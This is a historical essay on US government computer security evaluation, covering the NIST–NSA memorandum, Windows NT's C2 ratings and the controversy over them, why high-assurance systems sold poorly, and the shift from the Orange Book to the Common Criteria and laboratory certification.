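The law left the two agencies to work out many details of their cooperation. In March 1989 Kammer, now acting director of NIST, signed a memorandum of understanding with the NSA's director, Vice Admiral William Studeman. In the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989), Kammer described the memorandum as "a structure for discussions" when national security and civilian interests conflicted.

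The GAO was much less comfortable with the memorandum. Milton Socolar (1989), in *National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Agency's Memorandum*, told a House subcommittee that NIST seemed to have given the NSA more than the advisory role Congress intended. His main concern was a working group, with three members from each agency, that would review technical methods for protecting sensitive information before NIST made them public.

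If NIST wanted to develop, say, a new way of checking users' identities and the NSA's three members objected, the agencies had 60 days to agree. After that, either could take the dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce, and it could then go through the National Security Council to the President. NIST had to stop work on the disputed matter in the meantime. The law also allowed the President to overrule NIST, but only by rejecting or changing a standard and then telling Congress. Under the memorandum, he could settle the matter before there was a standard to reject, and Congress might never hear about it.

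NIST told the GAO that the group would review only proposed research and would have no power to approve standards. NIST also said the NSA had presented compelling security reasons for discussing such projects early. Socolar replied that even under this interpretation, the NSA could seriously delay a project that NIST considered worthwhile.

In another clause, NIST agreed to recognize the NSA's Orange Book ratings of trusted products without requiring further evaluation. Socolar feared that this would make NIST give up its own evaluations and defer to the NSA's standards.

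The clause was defensible if it meant only that NIST wouldn't test the same product again. An evaluation could take years, and repeating it would have wasted the expertise that Latham and Odom wanted to protect. NIST could accept a product's C2 rating and still decide that a civilian agency needed something else. The clause would have been harmful if it had kept NIST from checking for protections against fraud that the Orange Book didn't cover. Socolar recommended that the agencies write their explanations into the memorandum because its wording allowed both readings.

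The memorandum didn't legally bind the Secretary of Commerce, and Socolar acknowledged that NIST might still exercise strong control. NIST would have needed money and staff to do so. The advisory board that the law had created soon wrote to officials in Congress and the administration that it was concerned about NIST's computer security budget. If NIST had few experts, it would often have had to accept the NSA's judgment on technical questions, even though it had the final decision.

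### National Security Directive 42

President George H. W. Bush revised the structure of NSDD-145 in July 1990 with National Security Directive 42. The new directive again provided for an interagency committee, an executive agent and a national manager, but for national security systems rather than sensitive information throughout the government. Hansche describes the committee's job as developing policies, procedures and standards for those systems.

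The directive was classified, so civilian agencies needed an explanation of how it affected them. NIST (1991) provided one in a bulletin and said that the directive and the 1987 law had clarified the division of responsibilities between the two agencies.

The National Computer Security Center continued to rate commercial products, and any buyer could consult its list. The Defense Department could require those ratings in its own purchases. A civilian agency could ask for a C2 product in a contract, but the NSA could no longer use NSDD-145 to require it to. For sensitive unclassified information, only the Secretary of Commerce could make the Orange Book's requirements a compulsory government-wide standard, and NIST was free to recommend something different.

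## Windows NT and the evaluated configuration

In 1991, the year after President Bush signed that directive, Microsoft submitted Windows NT to the National Computer Security Center for a C2 rating. Windows NT was a business operating system with a Workstation edition for desktop computers and a Server edition for the machines that held shared files. According to Microsoft's security guide for administrators (1998), the evaluators began in early 1992 and soon realized this would be their most complex evaluation in many years. They had become good at evaluating versions of Unix, and NT was very different.

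Microsoft and the center agreed to evaluate NT in phases, so that customers wouldn't have to wait for the whole product. The evaluators would examine the core of the system on a few computers, then add more hardware and the networking functions. They finished the first phase in mid-1995, when NT 3.5 with Service Pack 3, a set of corrections, received a C2 rating. (Microsoft's pages variously give June, July and August.) It covered three models, the Compaq ProLiant 2000 and 4000 and Digital's DECpc AXP/150, all running stand-alone.

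Within those limits, the center recognized two features of NT that the Orange Book didn't require below B2. One was a trusted path, which users opened by pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete before logging in. The other was the separation of administrator and operator roles, with operators handling tasks such as backups.

C2 was still a modest rating. Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995) reported warnings from security experts that people with basic programming skills could easily break into NT.

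The lack of networking was a bigger limitation for most customers. In June 1995, around the time of the stand-alone rating, Microsoft (1995) was promoting NT Server 3.51 as "the network foundation for the new generation of business applications". An office that bought it had a different version from the rated one, used it mainly for networking, which the evaluators hadn't examined, and probably ran it on different hardware. Military sites did the same. *Ensuring a C2 level of trust and interoperability* (Lucas, 1996) used a military network running NT 3.51 as a case study.

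### Ed Curry's complaint

Ed Curry was a security analyst whose company had worked with Microsoft on the NT 3.5 rating. In 1998 he began a public campaign against Microsoft, and Glave described the campaign in *Should Feds Trust Windows NT?* (1998). Curry accused Microsoft of selling unevaluated versions of NT to agencies that needed a C2 product. According to Curry, Microsoft told the agencies that the newer versions were at least as secure as 3.5 and were going through review, and most agencies asked nothing more. He also said he had watched Microsoft's representatives at government trade shows pass off newer versions as C2 certified.

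Curry had developed a diagnostic program to check whether an installation of NT 3.5 met the requirements of the rating. He said that Microsoft broke an agreement to ship it with rated copies because the program might make federal buyers question NT's security, and that this left him close to bankruptcy.

Jason Garms, a security manager for NT at Microsoft, told Glave he didn't believe the company had ever claimed a C2 rating for NT 4.0. Microsoft's resource kit for NT 4.0 partly supports him. Its *Security* page correctly stated that version 3.5 had the rating and that 4.0 was still under evaluation. But its *C2 Security* page stated only that the center had successfully evaluated "Windows NT", which someone who had just bought 4.0 would naturally have taken to mean that version.

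Garms may have made a similar mistake himself. According to Glave, Garms said in May 1998 that NT 4.0 already had a European rating that the US government accepted as equivalent to C2. An earlier British rating had covered NT 3.51, but Microsoft didn't announce the rating for NT 4.0 until April 1999, in *ITSEC Rating Confirms Security of Windows NT 4.0*.

In October 1998 Curry took his documents to the Defense Department's director of information assurance, who didn't promise to stop using Microsoft products. According to GCN (1998), a newspaper for government technology staff, a Microsoft spokesman admitted that poorly worded text on the company's website might have caused misunderstandings about NT 4.0's rating. On this evidence, Microsoft was careless about version numbers in ways that favored its sales, but Curry's charge of deliberate deception rests mostly on his own word.

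The agencies were also responsible for what they bought. The NSA told Glave's publication, Wired News, that two directives required evaluated products for many Defense Department systems but allowed waivers. Sean Murphy, an engineer in Microsoft's federal sales group, said the company had never sold a federal agency a networked C2 system. He said some agencies had obtained exceptions because they knew NT 4.0 was in the certification process.

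Murphy expected the 4.0 rating by October 1998. The security company Symantec says the evaluation began in June 1998, a month after he spoke. It ended in December 1999. Agencies that got these exceptions were therefore relying on a rating that was more than a year and a half away and was not guaranteed.

### The network that received a C2

By then the NSA allowed approved commercial laboratories to evaluate systems, and Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) evaluated NT 4.0. Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) announced the C2 rating on 2 December 1999. The rating applied to NT 4.0 with Service Pack 6a and one further patch. It covered four server roles and two workstation roles, on stand-alone machines and on networks using TCP/IP, the internet's standard protocol.

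Microsoft added that C2 was widely acknowledged to be the highest rating a general-purpose operating system could achieve, but Multics, a general-purpose system, had received the higher B2 rating more than a decade earlier. Microsoft's guide for administrators was more accurate, noting that C2 was not high security by the government's standards.

The new rating was far more useful than the old one because it included a network, but Microsoft warned that the configuration had to match its guide exactly and that no other computer model could replace the four listed. The guide's specifications named two Compaq workstations, the 5100 and the 8000, and two ProLiant servers, the 6500 and the 7000, but Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2*, a page of answers to common questions, called all four of them ProLiants.

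The table compares the rated configuration with the way an agency office might ordinarily have set up NT 4.0 in early 2000. Any one of the differences would have put the office's system outside the rating.

| | Rated configuration | The office | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | Four Compaq models | Machines from several makers | Drivers that the evaluators never examined control the hardware |
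| Corrections | Service Pack 6a and the "C2 Update" | An older service pack | The system files are different |
| Network addresses | Fixed for each machine | Assigned automatically by a server | The evaluation left out the service that assigns them |
| Protocols | TCP/IP only | Also IPX, for older Novell servers | The evaluation left out this network code |
| Outside connections | None; the network is physically protected | A modem for staff who dial in | People outside the building can reach the network |
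| Web server | None | Microsoft's Internet Information Server | It runs as part of the system, but the evaluation left it out |
| Applications | None that replace system files | Whatever the staff need | An installer may overwrite part of the trusted computing base (TCB) |
| Tape drive | On a server in a locked room | On a server in the open office | A special tape can replace the drive's built-in software |

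Staying within the rated configuration also took continuing work. Every machine kept its own audit log, and NT had no central one. Administrators had to set each clock by hand, because otherwise the combined logs might show a user logging out before logging in. The evaluation assumed that anyone with administrative rights on one machine was equally trusted on all of them, but NT couldn't enforce this, so organizations had to do so through their own procedures.

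Before installing an application, an administrator had to find out whether it would replace any system files. Microsoft suggested setting aside one correctly configured computer as a baseline, installing the application on another, and comparing the two.

### The case for rating an exact configuration

The evaluators had good reason to be so specific. Microsoft described NT's TCB as the code that ran in kernel mode, the processor's privileged state, plus the tools administrators used to manage the system. A driver for another company's disk controller would also run in kernel mode, and a faulty one might let a program read any file on the disk, whatever the file's permissions. The evaluators couldn't vouch for a driver they had never seen. If the center had given its C2 rating to "Windows NT" in general, it would have been vouching for drivers and versions that nobody had written yet.

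Accreditation was supposed to deal with everything else. Microsoft told customers in a note that no operating system is "C2 certified", because only a particular installation can be certified. *Evaluation versus Certification*, another page of the resource kit, gave two examples. A university laboratory might prevent its computers from booting from a floppy disk, to keep out viruses. A Top Secret defense laboratory might need a fiber-optic network, because ordinary cables give off signals that a spy can pick up.

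A site could legitimately depart from the rated configuration. For example, it could add a modem and ask its approving authority to judge the extra risk. Microsoft described the rated configuration as a "building block" that an organization could modify if it measured and accepted the risks.

Russ Cooper, who ran a mailing list about NT's vulnerabilities, disagreed. He told Glave that adding a modem or changing the network adapter made the certification "worthless". That goes too far, because the evaluators had examined the code that enforces file permissions, and a new network adapter doesn't change that code. Microsoft was entitled to tell customers that the evaluation was significant even if they didn't use the exact configuration.

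After each change to an evaluated system, someone has to work out which of the evaluators' conclusions still hold. When a manufacturer released a new version under the Ratings Maintenance Program, its trained analyst did this. At a customer's site, whoever ran the computers had to do it.

Microsoft had also been too quick to assume that the conclusions would apply to NT 4.0. It stated in its resource kit that the new version's architectural changes didn't affect the security subsystem and were not expected to affect the evaluations. But even with that subsystem unchanged, a mistake anywhere in the kernel-mode code could have defeated the access controls. The NT 4.0 that eventually received a C2 rating also included several years of corrections made after Microsoft first shipped it.

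### Why sites ran something else

There is little direct evidence of how many sites ran a rated configuration or analysed their departures from it, but several observers thought few did. Lucas concluded in 1996 that problems were keeping trusted systems out of reach for many government organizations. Cooper said long delays had led most of the government to ignore the ratings for unclassified applications. Rothke (2001), in *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria?*, wrote that most government facilities had failed to implement the Rainbow Series. These are opinions rather than counts, but they are consistent with each other and with Murphy's admission about networked systems.

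An agency had good reason not to want the rated configuration, which in 1998 was still NT 3.5 on a machine with no network connection. Microsoft's current office software, Office 97, didn't support that version. Microsoft eventually stopped including 3.5 on its CDs, so customers had to request it specially. A Microsoft engineer told Glave that the Defense Department could never buy a certified system, because the required hardware was long obsolete by the time the rating arrived.

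The 1999 rating briefly closed the gap. Michael Jacobs of the NSA welcomed its coverage of the service pack Microsoft was then shipping. Two months later, Menke (2000) reported in *If you need C2 security, you'll have to stick with NT 4.0* that agencies with a firm C2 requirement would have to wait two years or more before adopting Windows 2000. Even agencies that already had NT 4.0 needed a new service pack and several patches to qualify.

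To properly accredit something newer than the evaluated configuration, an agency needed people who understood the system well enough to judge, for example, whether an unexamined driver weakened NT's file protection. That required knowledge of both the driver and the kernel. Even the center had struggled to hire such people, and an ordinary agency office was unlikely to have any.

Even so, the rating seems to have helped Microsoft. Mathew Mahoney, an analyst at the research firm IDC, called it "a big factor" in the Defense Department's adoption of NT, but it can't have been the only one. In *C2 Certification*, Lent (1995) cited an IDC survey that found NT at 23 percent of federal sites and noted that it had been gaining ground without a C2 rating. In a later IDC survey, government buyers' leading reason for planning to buy NT was the availability of commercial software, although the survey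 didn't offer security as an answer. One explanation that fits this evidence is that officials wanted NT for the commercial software that ran on it, and the C2 rating made the purchase easier to justify.

### Windows 2000 and the friendly user

In October 2002 Windows 2000 received a certificate under the Common Criteria, the international successor to the Orange Book. Its assurance level was EAL4, the fourth of seven. SAIC again did the evaluation. NIAP, the American body that checked SAIC's work, wrote in its report that the document was not an endorsement and gave no warranty. Microsoft nevertheless "heavily touted" the certificate, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003).

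To understand the certificate, a buyer also had to read the Protection Profile, which set out the security requirements and the conditions under which they were supposed to be enough. In *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, argued that these conditions made the certificate almost useless to ordinary customers. The profile assumed a well-managed organization whose users were not hostile, and it required protection against accidents and casual snooping but not against a determined attacker.

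*Data Protection and Security*, a METU OpenCourseWare course page, reproduces his translation into plain English, which begins "Don't hook this to the internet, don't run email". He adds that customers should install only software whose developers they trust completely, and that if one of their employees turns against them, "you are toast".

An office that used Windows 2000 for email could therefore rely less on the system's evaluation than one that ran NT 4.0 with an unlisted network adapter. Changing the adapter left most of the evaluators' conclusions intact, but connecting to the internet exposed the system to hostile strangers, and the profile did not cover whether Windows could withstand them.

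The profile at least stated its assumptions in one place, while a buyer of NT 4.0 had to piece them together from warnings in a long guide. But it described the level of risk it was meant for as "moderate", which Shapiro thought misleading. In *Windows 2000 declared secure*, an email discussion that November, Shapiro (2002) complained of "grade inflation". He believed the people behind the Common Criteria were modestly exaggerating what the levels achieved because they feared that manufacturers and buyers would see assurance as impossibly difficult.

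Adam Shostack objected that people did consider EAL4 products good enough for serious use. Shapiro agreed that businesses thought so but said they were wrong, because attackers routinely broke into these systems.

Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, thought Shapiro had the general idea right but that people who cited him often misunderstood the Common Criteria. Jarvis noted that Protection Profiles were optional and had probably caught on less than their inventors expected, partly because independent groups needed much time and effort to write them. The Common Criteria did not require buyers to accept a profile that assumed friendly users. A group of buyers could have written one for offices connected to the internet, but they would have needed much the same expertise that agencies lacked when they departed from the rated version of NT.

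## Why high-assurance systems did not sell

Few manufacturers moved up from C2 to B2 and above, where the National Computer Security Center thought the real work began. Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, of which 61 were at C1, C2 or B1 and only 15 were at B2 or above, including 4 at A1.

The table groups his yearly figures into three periods. The middle period runs from 1987, when the government adopted a policy requiring C2 products for some systems, to 1992, the target year in the policy's slogan.

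| Class | 1984–1986 | 1987–1992 | 1993–1998 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C2 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 32 |
| B1 | 0 | 9 | 19 | 28 |
| B2, B3 or A1 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 15 |
| All classes | 8 | 22 | 46 | 76 |

Repeat evaluations of new versions inflate these figures. By 1990, for example, three B1 products had gone through four evaluations. Repeats matter most at the top of the scale, where there were few products. Secure Xenix, a version of Unix for personal computers, received two of the six B2 ratings, and Multics and a secure local network received one each.

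High ratings became more common over time, but Lipner reports that nobody started a new system intended for B2 or above after the center shifted its attention to C2 in the late 1980s. If he is right, the later high ratings went to new versions of older products and to projects already under way.

### Too few buyers to repay the cost

The Anderson panel had wanted the government to pay for secure systems. Chokhani explained that under the evaluation program, manufacturers instead developed them with their own money, which they had to recover through sales. Lipner attributes the shortage of high-rated products largely to limited demand from the government and everyone else.

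The manufacturers' experience supports him. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of its original SCOMP systems, and Digital cancelled its VAX kernel. IBM built the B2 version of Xenix in the mid-1980s, then gave it to Trusted Information Systems, a consulting company founded by Stephen Walker, rather than keep marketing it. All three companies had already paid for development, so they had good reason to look hard for customers.

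But the number of buyers also depended on the price, which was high partly because there were so few buyers. Suppose a company spends $15 million developing a high-assurance product and getting it through evaluation. To cover that cost, it has to earn $500,000 per copy if it sells 30 copies, but only $5,000 per copy if it sells 3,000. MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Secure products were expensive and out of date by the time they reached the market, so agencies bought cheaper, newer ones, which kept sales low and the cost per copy high. Poor sales therefore don't prove that agencies had no use for the security.

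Many agencies at least thought they wanted strong security. C. Bonneau, whom MacKenzie and Pottinger interviewed about SCOMP, recalled requests for proposals that implied it, but said the agencies later "waived, watered down" the requirements. It seems that the people who wrote the specifications cared about security, but the agencies gave priority to price and convenience when they bought.

Private companies could have made the market much larger. The center assumed they would want mandatory controls, and in 1982 Lipner himself published a paper on commercial uses for these controls. By 1990, he says, it was clear that commercial customers didn't need them and wouldn't use them.

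MacKenzie and Pottinger give several reasons why companies didn't buy high-assurance systems. Companies had no elaborate system of clearances for the labels to enforce, and they didn't think they faced attackers as capable as the military's. Banks cared more about integrity than secrecy. Division C had enough features for these customers, and they didn't mind its modest assurance.

The remaining customers were defense and intelligence agencies, and export controls made it hard to sell even to those of allied countries. The government restricted exports because adversaries with secure computers are harder to spy on. But it was also asking manufacturers to finance these products from sales, which the controls limited.

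### Mandatory control in daily use

The Naval Research Laboratory tried the Bell–LaPadula model for electronic mail, in what Lipner identifies as the Military Message Experiment. People found the system almost unusable, which was a more basic problem than price.

The model's two rules got in the way of ordinary work such as answering mail. Suppose an officer works in a Top Secret session so that she can read all her mail. A Confidential message arrives, asking when a truck will be ready. She can read it, but she can't send a Confidential reply, because that would be writing to a lower level. She can't even mark the message as answered, since the mark would change a lower-level file. To reply, she has to start a Confidential session, where she can't see the Top Secret message that explains what the truck is for.

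The designer could exempt the mail program from the write rule. The officer could then reply without changing sessions, but nothing in the model would stop her from pasting a Top Secret sentence into the reply by mistake.

Schaefer had seen similar frustration in the late 1960s with ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built for ARPA. He often flew from California to the Pentagon to help the system's military users. ADEPT-50 gave each new file the highest classification of any file the user had opened during the session. Only people with access to all of those files could open the new one.

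A user might open a Secret file that she shares with Smith and a Confidential file that she shares with Brown, then write a harmless note. The system classifies the note as Secret, and neither Smith nor Brown can read it. Schaefer says that files quickly became inaccessible to everyone but their authors, and that users often could not reopen files they had just closed.

Even so, the military kept using ADEPT-50 well into the 1970s. Lipner also cites informal reports that mandatory controls were useful at the Air Force Data Services Center. There, the programmers' models only had to move up to the analysts' Top Secret level, which the rules allow, whereas mail has to move in both directions.

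The model's awkwardness is therefore a good explanation for poor sales to offices that exchanged messages at several levels, and such offices became much more common as networks spread. It is a weaker explanation for poor sales to agencies whose work resembled the Data Services Center's.

### Delay and the move to personal computers

Schaefer blames the evaluation process. He says its length and caution ended up "killing off vendor participation", largely because companies couldn't predict how long an evaluation would take or what it would cost. Criteria creep made any estimate less reliable.

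C2 evaluations were also slow, but manufacturers kept submitting products for them. The evaluation of Windows NT 3.5 took more than three years. Delay probably mattered less for C2 products because most were a company's standard operating system, which it could sell while it waited for the rating. A high-assurance system was usually a separate product that few people would buy without a rating, so a year's delay cost its maker a year of sales.

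Most of the early high-assurance projects were for time-sharing, but customers were moving to personal computers and workstations while manufacturers were building these systems. When computers are cheap, an office can put Secret work on one machine and Top Secret work on another instead of buying a multilevel system.

The Anderson panel had expected this. In a passage that Schaefer quotes, it predicted that mainframes would become effectively "free" and that each user could have a separate computer, but that people would still need secure systems because they would share databases and pass information to one another. Both predictions proved right as networks spread.

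Old hardware was part of Digital's problem, but it can't have been the reason IBM decided that Secure Xenix wasn't worth marketing. Secure Xenix ran on the kind of computer that customers were moving to.

MacKenzie and Pottinger are also cautious about the end of the Cold War as an explanation. Defense budget cuts made expensive special systems harder to justify, but the market for high security was already in trouble in the 1980s.

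### What buyers could see

Faigin's simpler explanation, in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, is that "people don't pay for invisible assurance". Buyers can see that a product is slow, expensive or missing a feature, but it is much harder for them to see that its developers searched thoroughly for covert channels. A failed attack may also leave no visible sign.

The best evidence is Honeywell's estimate that aiming for A1 instead of B3 would add at most 5 percent to SCOMP's market. Because the two classes differed only in assurance, the estimate comes close to measuring how much customers valued additional assurance alone. But it was only one company's forecast, and it concerned the last step on the scale. Customers who saw little difference between B3 and A1 might still have cared about the one between C2 and B2.

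The ratings were supposed to solve this problem by summarizing evidence that buyers couldn't judge. Walker told MacKenzie and Pottinger that ordinary program managers didn't understand what went into a B2 system, "but they know what to do with it". Some buyers asked for A1 in their contracts when they didn't need it, which suggests that they noticed the ratings.

A buyer couldn't tell from a rating what would go wrong with a lower-rated product. The center could explain that a C2 system didn't stop Trojan horses, but it had no figures for how often anyone used one against an agency like the buyer's. For an agency that doubted the threat, as some had during the negotiations over the standard, B2 was an extra expense with no obvious return.

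### How purchasing rules worked against the ratings

Even an agency that knew it needed a high-rated product might not be allowed to require one. A procurement officer rejected the Air Force's B2 requirement as anticompetitive. Waiting a few years would hardly have helped, because in 1990 the only general-purpose operating systems rated B2 or above were still Multics and SCOMP, both made by Honeywell.

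A B2 requirement could be competitive only if another manufacturer built a B2 system, but other manufacturers had little reason to build one until agencies started requiring B2. The evaluation program couldn't solve this problem because it could only rate products that manufacturers chose to submit.

Honeywell's market position also makes it hard to tell why customers rejected Multics. Schaefer says that Multics hardware was less popular than IBM's or Digital's mainframes, which cost less, and that Multics was harder to use than Unix. An agency that turned it down might have wanted B2 security but not a new computer supplier.

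Requesting A1 systems where B1 would have been enough did not help the market either. So few products qualified that an agency would probably have to wait or waive the requirement. Requesting B1 would have given more manufacturers a chance to compete, and perhaps a reason to go on to B2.

The center's own offices set a poor example. Schaefer says that he and his colleagues couldn't get the director or most of the office chiefs to use any commercial product on the Evaluated Products List, including Dockmaster, or the C2-rated Windows NT during the "C2 by '92" campaign. He must be mistaken about the product or the date, since NT didn't receive its first rating until 1995.

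These managers had better access than anyone to advice about the threat and what the ratings meant, so their refusal is strong evidence that the products were unpleasant to use. Schaefer says that trusted systems weren't known for friendly interfaces and that the mandatory rules confused and frustrated new users. The refusal is weaker evidence about whether people valued the security, because the managers might have accepted the same protection in a more convenient system.

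### "C2 by '92"

In the late 1980s the center turned its attention to the lower evaluation classes, with the slogan "C2 by '92". Donald Latham of the Defense Department issued the formal policy behind it in 1987 for an interagency committee. The policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems. The center hoped this would create enough demand that manufacturers would fill the Evaluated Products List. Lipner thinks its leaders had probably also begun to accept that the Bell–LaPadula model had serious limitations.

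He believes the campaign worked, at least by default. Most manufacturers submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, so it became hard for an agency to buy a commercial system that hadn't gone through one.

The yearly figures support a weaker claim. The center completed five C2 evaluations from 1984 to 1986 and nine from 1987 to 1992, a slight drop from about 1.7 a year to 1.5. The rate then doubled to three a year from 1993 to 1998, after the target date had passed.

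Some of that delay is expected, because a company that responded to the policy in 1987 still had to prepare its product and get it through evaluation. But B1 evaluations also rose from nine to nineteen, although the policy didn't require B1. Repeat evaluations inflate the later numbers, and the figures don't show how much of the growth would have happened without the policy.

Faigin credits the campaign with getting file permissions, audit logs, login controls and the clearing of reused storage into more products. He also thinks it was one reason Windows NT had stronger security than the consumer versions of Windows. In a comment on *Musings on a Book of Orange*, a participant in the program's early years disagreed about its effect on assurance. He said very few products were evaluated, most had unrealistically limited configurations, and they were typically years behind the market.

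These claims are compatible. Once a manufacturer added an audit log to its standard product, every customer got one. But judging from Windows NT, few customers ran the configuration that the center had evaluated. The campaign could therefore spread C2 features widely without giving most agencies an evaluated system.

The same participant thought the program did the most good through people. Its evaluators taught manufacturers a common vocabulary, and engineers took that knowledge with them when they changed jobs. If so, the number of ratings understates the program's influence, though it is hard to say by how much.

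### Whether the technology or the market failed

Lipner concludes that the Orange Book's drawbacks appear to outweigh its benefits. He credits it with making manufacturers more aware of security and establishing that governments could evaluate commercial products. But he thinks it drew researchers, and some manufacturers, into "blind alleys" such as mandatory security and its formal models, excessive documentation, and file-permission features that customers never used. He leaves open whether manufacturers would have added the useful C2 features anyway.

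Schaefer rejected the view that the technology was a dead end. Writing about two decades after the Orange Book appeared, he complained that essentially no commercial systems in use had protection equal to Multics at B2 or Gemini's A1 network component. He thought the systems that replaced them were easier to break into than ever. He blamed the evaluation process, the shortage of experienced developers and evaluators, and resistance from customers, but conceded that returning to the old approach no longer seemed feasible.

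Schaefer and Lipner had both taken part in the work they were judging. Schaefer had helped write the criteria, and Lipner had cancelled Digital's A1 project. Lipner later created Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a different approach to making products secure.

They agree that few people bought high-assurance systems but disagree about whether more people should have. Sales figures can't settle the question, because customers who wanted the protection also had to accept the high price, the old hardware and the awkward interface.

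Records of how sites used these systems would be more informative. A site with Multics or SCOMP could let people with different clearances share the machine, or it could clear every user for all the data and leave most of the security features it had paid for unused. If most sites mixed clearances for years, Schaefer would have a good case that the technology met a real need. Single-level use at most sites would support Lipner.

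Purchasing files would help to explain the waivers. If an agency dropped a B2 requirement because no product was ready, the cause was slow development and evaluation, but if it did so when a suitable product was available at a similar price, it didn't value the security very much.

Comparing break-ins on B2 and C2 systems with similar data and connections would also help. A fair comparison would be difficult because there were few B2 systems and attackers may have preferred to study more common ones.

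The "C2 by '92" policy is the closest thing to an experiment on what happens when the government requires a rating. The number of C2 products eventually grew, but C2, unlike B2, seldom required manufacturers to rebuild a system. The government would have had to require B2 for several years, without waivers, to find out whether manufacturers would rebuild their systems for a guaranteed market.

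## From the Orange Book to the Common Criteria

The National Computer Security Center (NCSC) evaluated only American companies' products, so other governments set up their own schemes. Lipner reports that many of these followed the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC), which France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom drew up together around 1990. An American company that wanted government customers on both sides of the Atlantic then had to go through two evaluations.

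ITSEC rated features and assurance separately. The manufacturer described the product's security features, either in its own terms or by claiming a predefined class. Classes F-C1 to F-B3 copied the features of the Orange Book's classes, and others covered needs the Orange Book had neglected, such as integrity. The evaluators then gave the product an assurance level from E0 to E6. The bank in the earlier example, which wanted strong evidence but no labels, could ask for F-C2 at E5. The center had rejected this kind of choice in 1982.

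Talks about a single international scheme began in the early 1990s and produced the Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and ITSEC. In October 1998 the United States, Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom agreed to accept one another's certificates, according to GAO's *Information Assurance* (2006), a review of the American scheme.

### From a threat to a test

The Common Criteria kept ITSEC's separation of security features from assurance and gave buyers the Protection Profile, a standard way to state what they wanted from a type of product, such as a firewall. A Security Target describes one manufacturer's product, the features under evaluation and the intended conditions of use. Every evaluation needs a Security Target, but a Protection Profile is optional. The Security Target specifies an Evaluation Assurance Level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which determines how thoroughly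 the evaluators examine the product.

Suppose several agencies want an operating system for shared office computers and worry that somebody will guess a password at the login screen. The process might go as follows:

1. The agencies write a Protection Profile. It names the threat, an outsider at the keyboard who tries many passwords, and states what the agencies assume, for example that administrators are honest.
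2. They pick a requirement from the Common Criteria's catalogue. The one for failed logins has blanks for the number of attempts and for what the system does next. The agencies fill in "between 3 and 10" and "lock the account".
3. A manufacturer writes a Security Target that claims to meet the profile. It completes the requirement with five attempts and a lock of 30 minutes, and names the exact version of the product.
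4. Evaluators enter five wrong passwords, check that the account locks, and check that it stays locked for 30 minutes.

An attacker who waits out each lock still gets about 240 guesses a day. The evaluators don't judge whether that is slow enough, because the agencies decided that when they wrote the profile. The evaluation also covers only what the Security Target includes. If the manufacturer leaves out a remote-login service that allows unlimited guesses, the product can pass even though an attacker can get in through that service.

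The table shows how the work on this one feature might grow at higher levels. The second column uses GAO's labels, and the last gives the Orange Book class usually matched with each level.

| Level | What the evaluators test | In the example | Rough match |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionality | They try the lock and read the manual | None |
| EAL2 | Structure | They also study an outline of the design and the manufacturer's own tests | C1 |
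| EAL3 | Methodology | They also check how the manufacturer controls its development work | C2 |
| EAL4 | Methodology and design | They also study the detailed design and samples of the code, and look for ways around the lock | B1 |
| EAL5 | Semiformal design | The manufacturer describes the design in a structured notation, and the product must resist moderately capable attackers | B2 |
| EAL6 | Semiformal verified design | The product must resist highly capable attackers | B3 |
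| EAL7 | Formal design | The manufacturer specifies the design mathematically, and the evaluators confirm all of its test results | A1 |

The last column is misleading because it compares only assurance, and an EAL4 product may lack features that B1 required. A B1 product had to label its files and enforce the Bell–LaPadula rules, but Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate without doing either. A firewall can also reach EAL4, although it may have no users' files to protect.

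The match can also underrate a product. STOP OS, a descendant of the A1-rated SCOMP, was certified in 2012 at EAL4+, which the table would match to B1. The plus sign means that it met some requirements beyond EAL4. BAE Systems' announcement, *BAE Systems STOP OS Secure Application Platform Achieves Common Criteria EAL 4+* (Dark Reading, 2012), described EAL4+ as the highest rating that international agreements recognized. A company had little commercial reason to pay for a higher level that foreign governments didn't have to accept.

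### Laboratories that the manufacturer pays

Under the Common Criteria, commercial laboratories took over most of the work that NCSC teams had done. In the United States, the NSA and NIST formed the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) in 1997 to run the scheme. By 2006 there were ten accredited laboratories, and a manufacturer could choose any of them and negotiate the price.

The laboratory tests the product and sends its report to NIAP. If NIAP accepts the findings, it issues a certificate and publishes a shorter validation report, while the laboratory's report stays private. GAO found that by 2006 NIST had stopped taking part in these reviews and left them to the NSA, which also had to do any testing above EAL4.

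Other countries have similar national bodies. By February 2006, 22 countries belonged to the recognition arrangement. Nine issued certificates, and the others had only agreed to accept them. NIAP (2023) put the membership at 31. Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a country that accepts certificates, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

This system solved the shortage of evaluators but created a conflict of interest. The manufacturer wants a certificate, and a laboratory that raises too many objections may lose the next contract to a more lenient competitor. The agency that will rely on the product isn't a party to the contract. Mutual recognition worsens the problem, because a manufacturer can also look for a lenient country, and every other member has to accept the result.

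As a safeguard, a NIST program reviews each American laboratory every year, and a new laboratory must carry out its first evaluation under NIAP's supervision. NIAP's staff, called validators, also follow every evaluation and review the results in stages. Buyers can read the Security Target to see what the laboratory examined.

Accreditation shows that a laboratory is competent and follows the rules, but it doesn't guarantee any particular result. Much therefore depends on the validators, and GAO found that NIAP was running short of them. NIAP lost about ten validators in fiscal year 2005 and needed one to two years to train each replacement, while 142 products were in evaluation and another five to seven arrived each month.

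### What an evaluation cost and what it found

NIAP's director, Jean Schaffer, gave a conference some figures collected from the laboratories, which Shostack, in *Common Criteria*, reproduced from a news report:

| | EAL2 | EAL4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $100,000 to $170,000 | $300,000 to $750,000 |
| Time | 4 to 6 months | 1 to 2 years |

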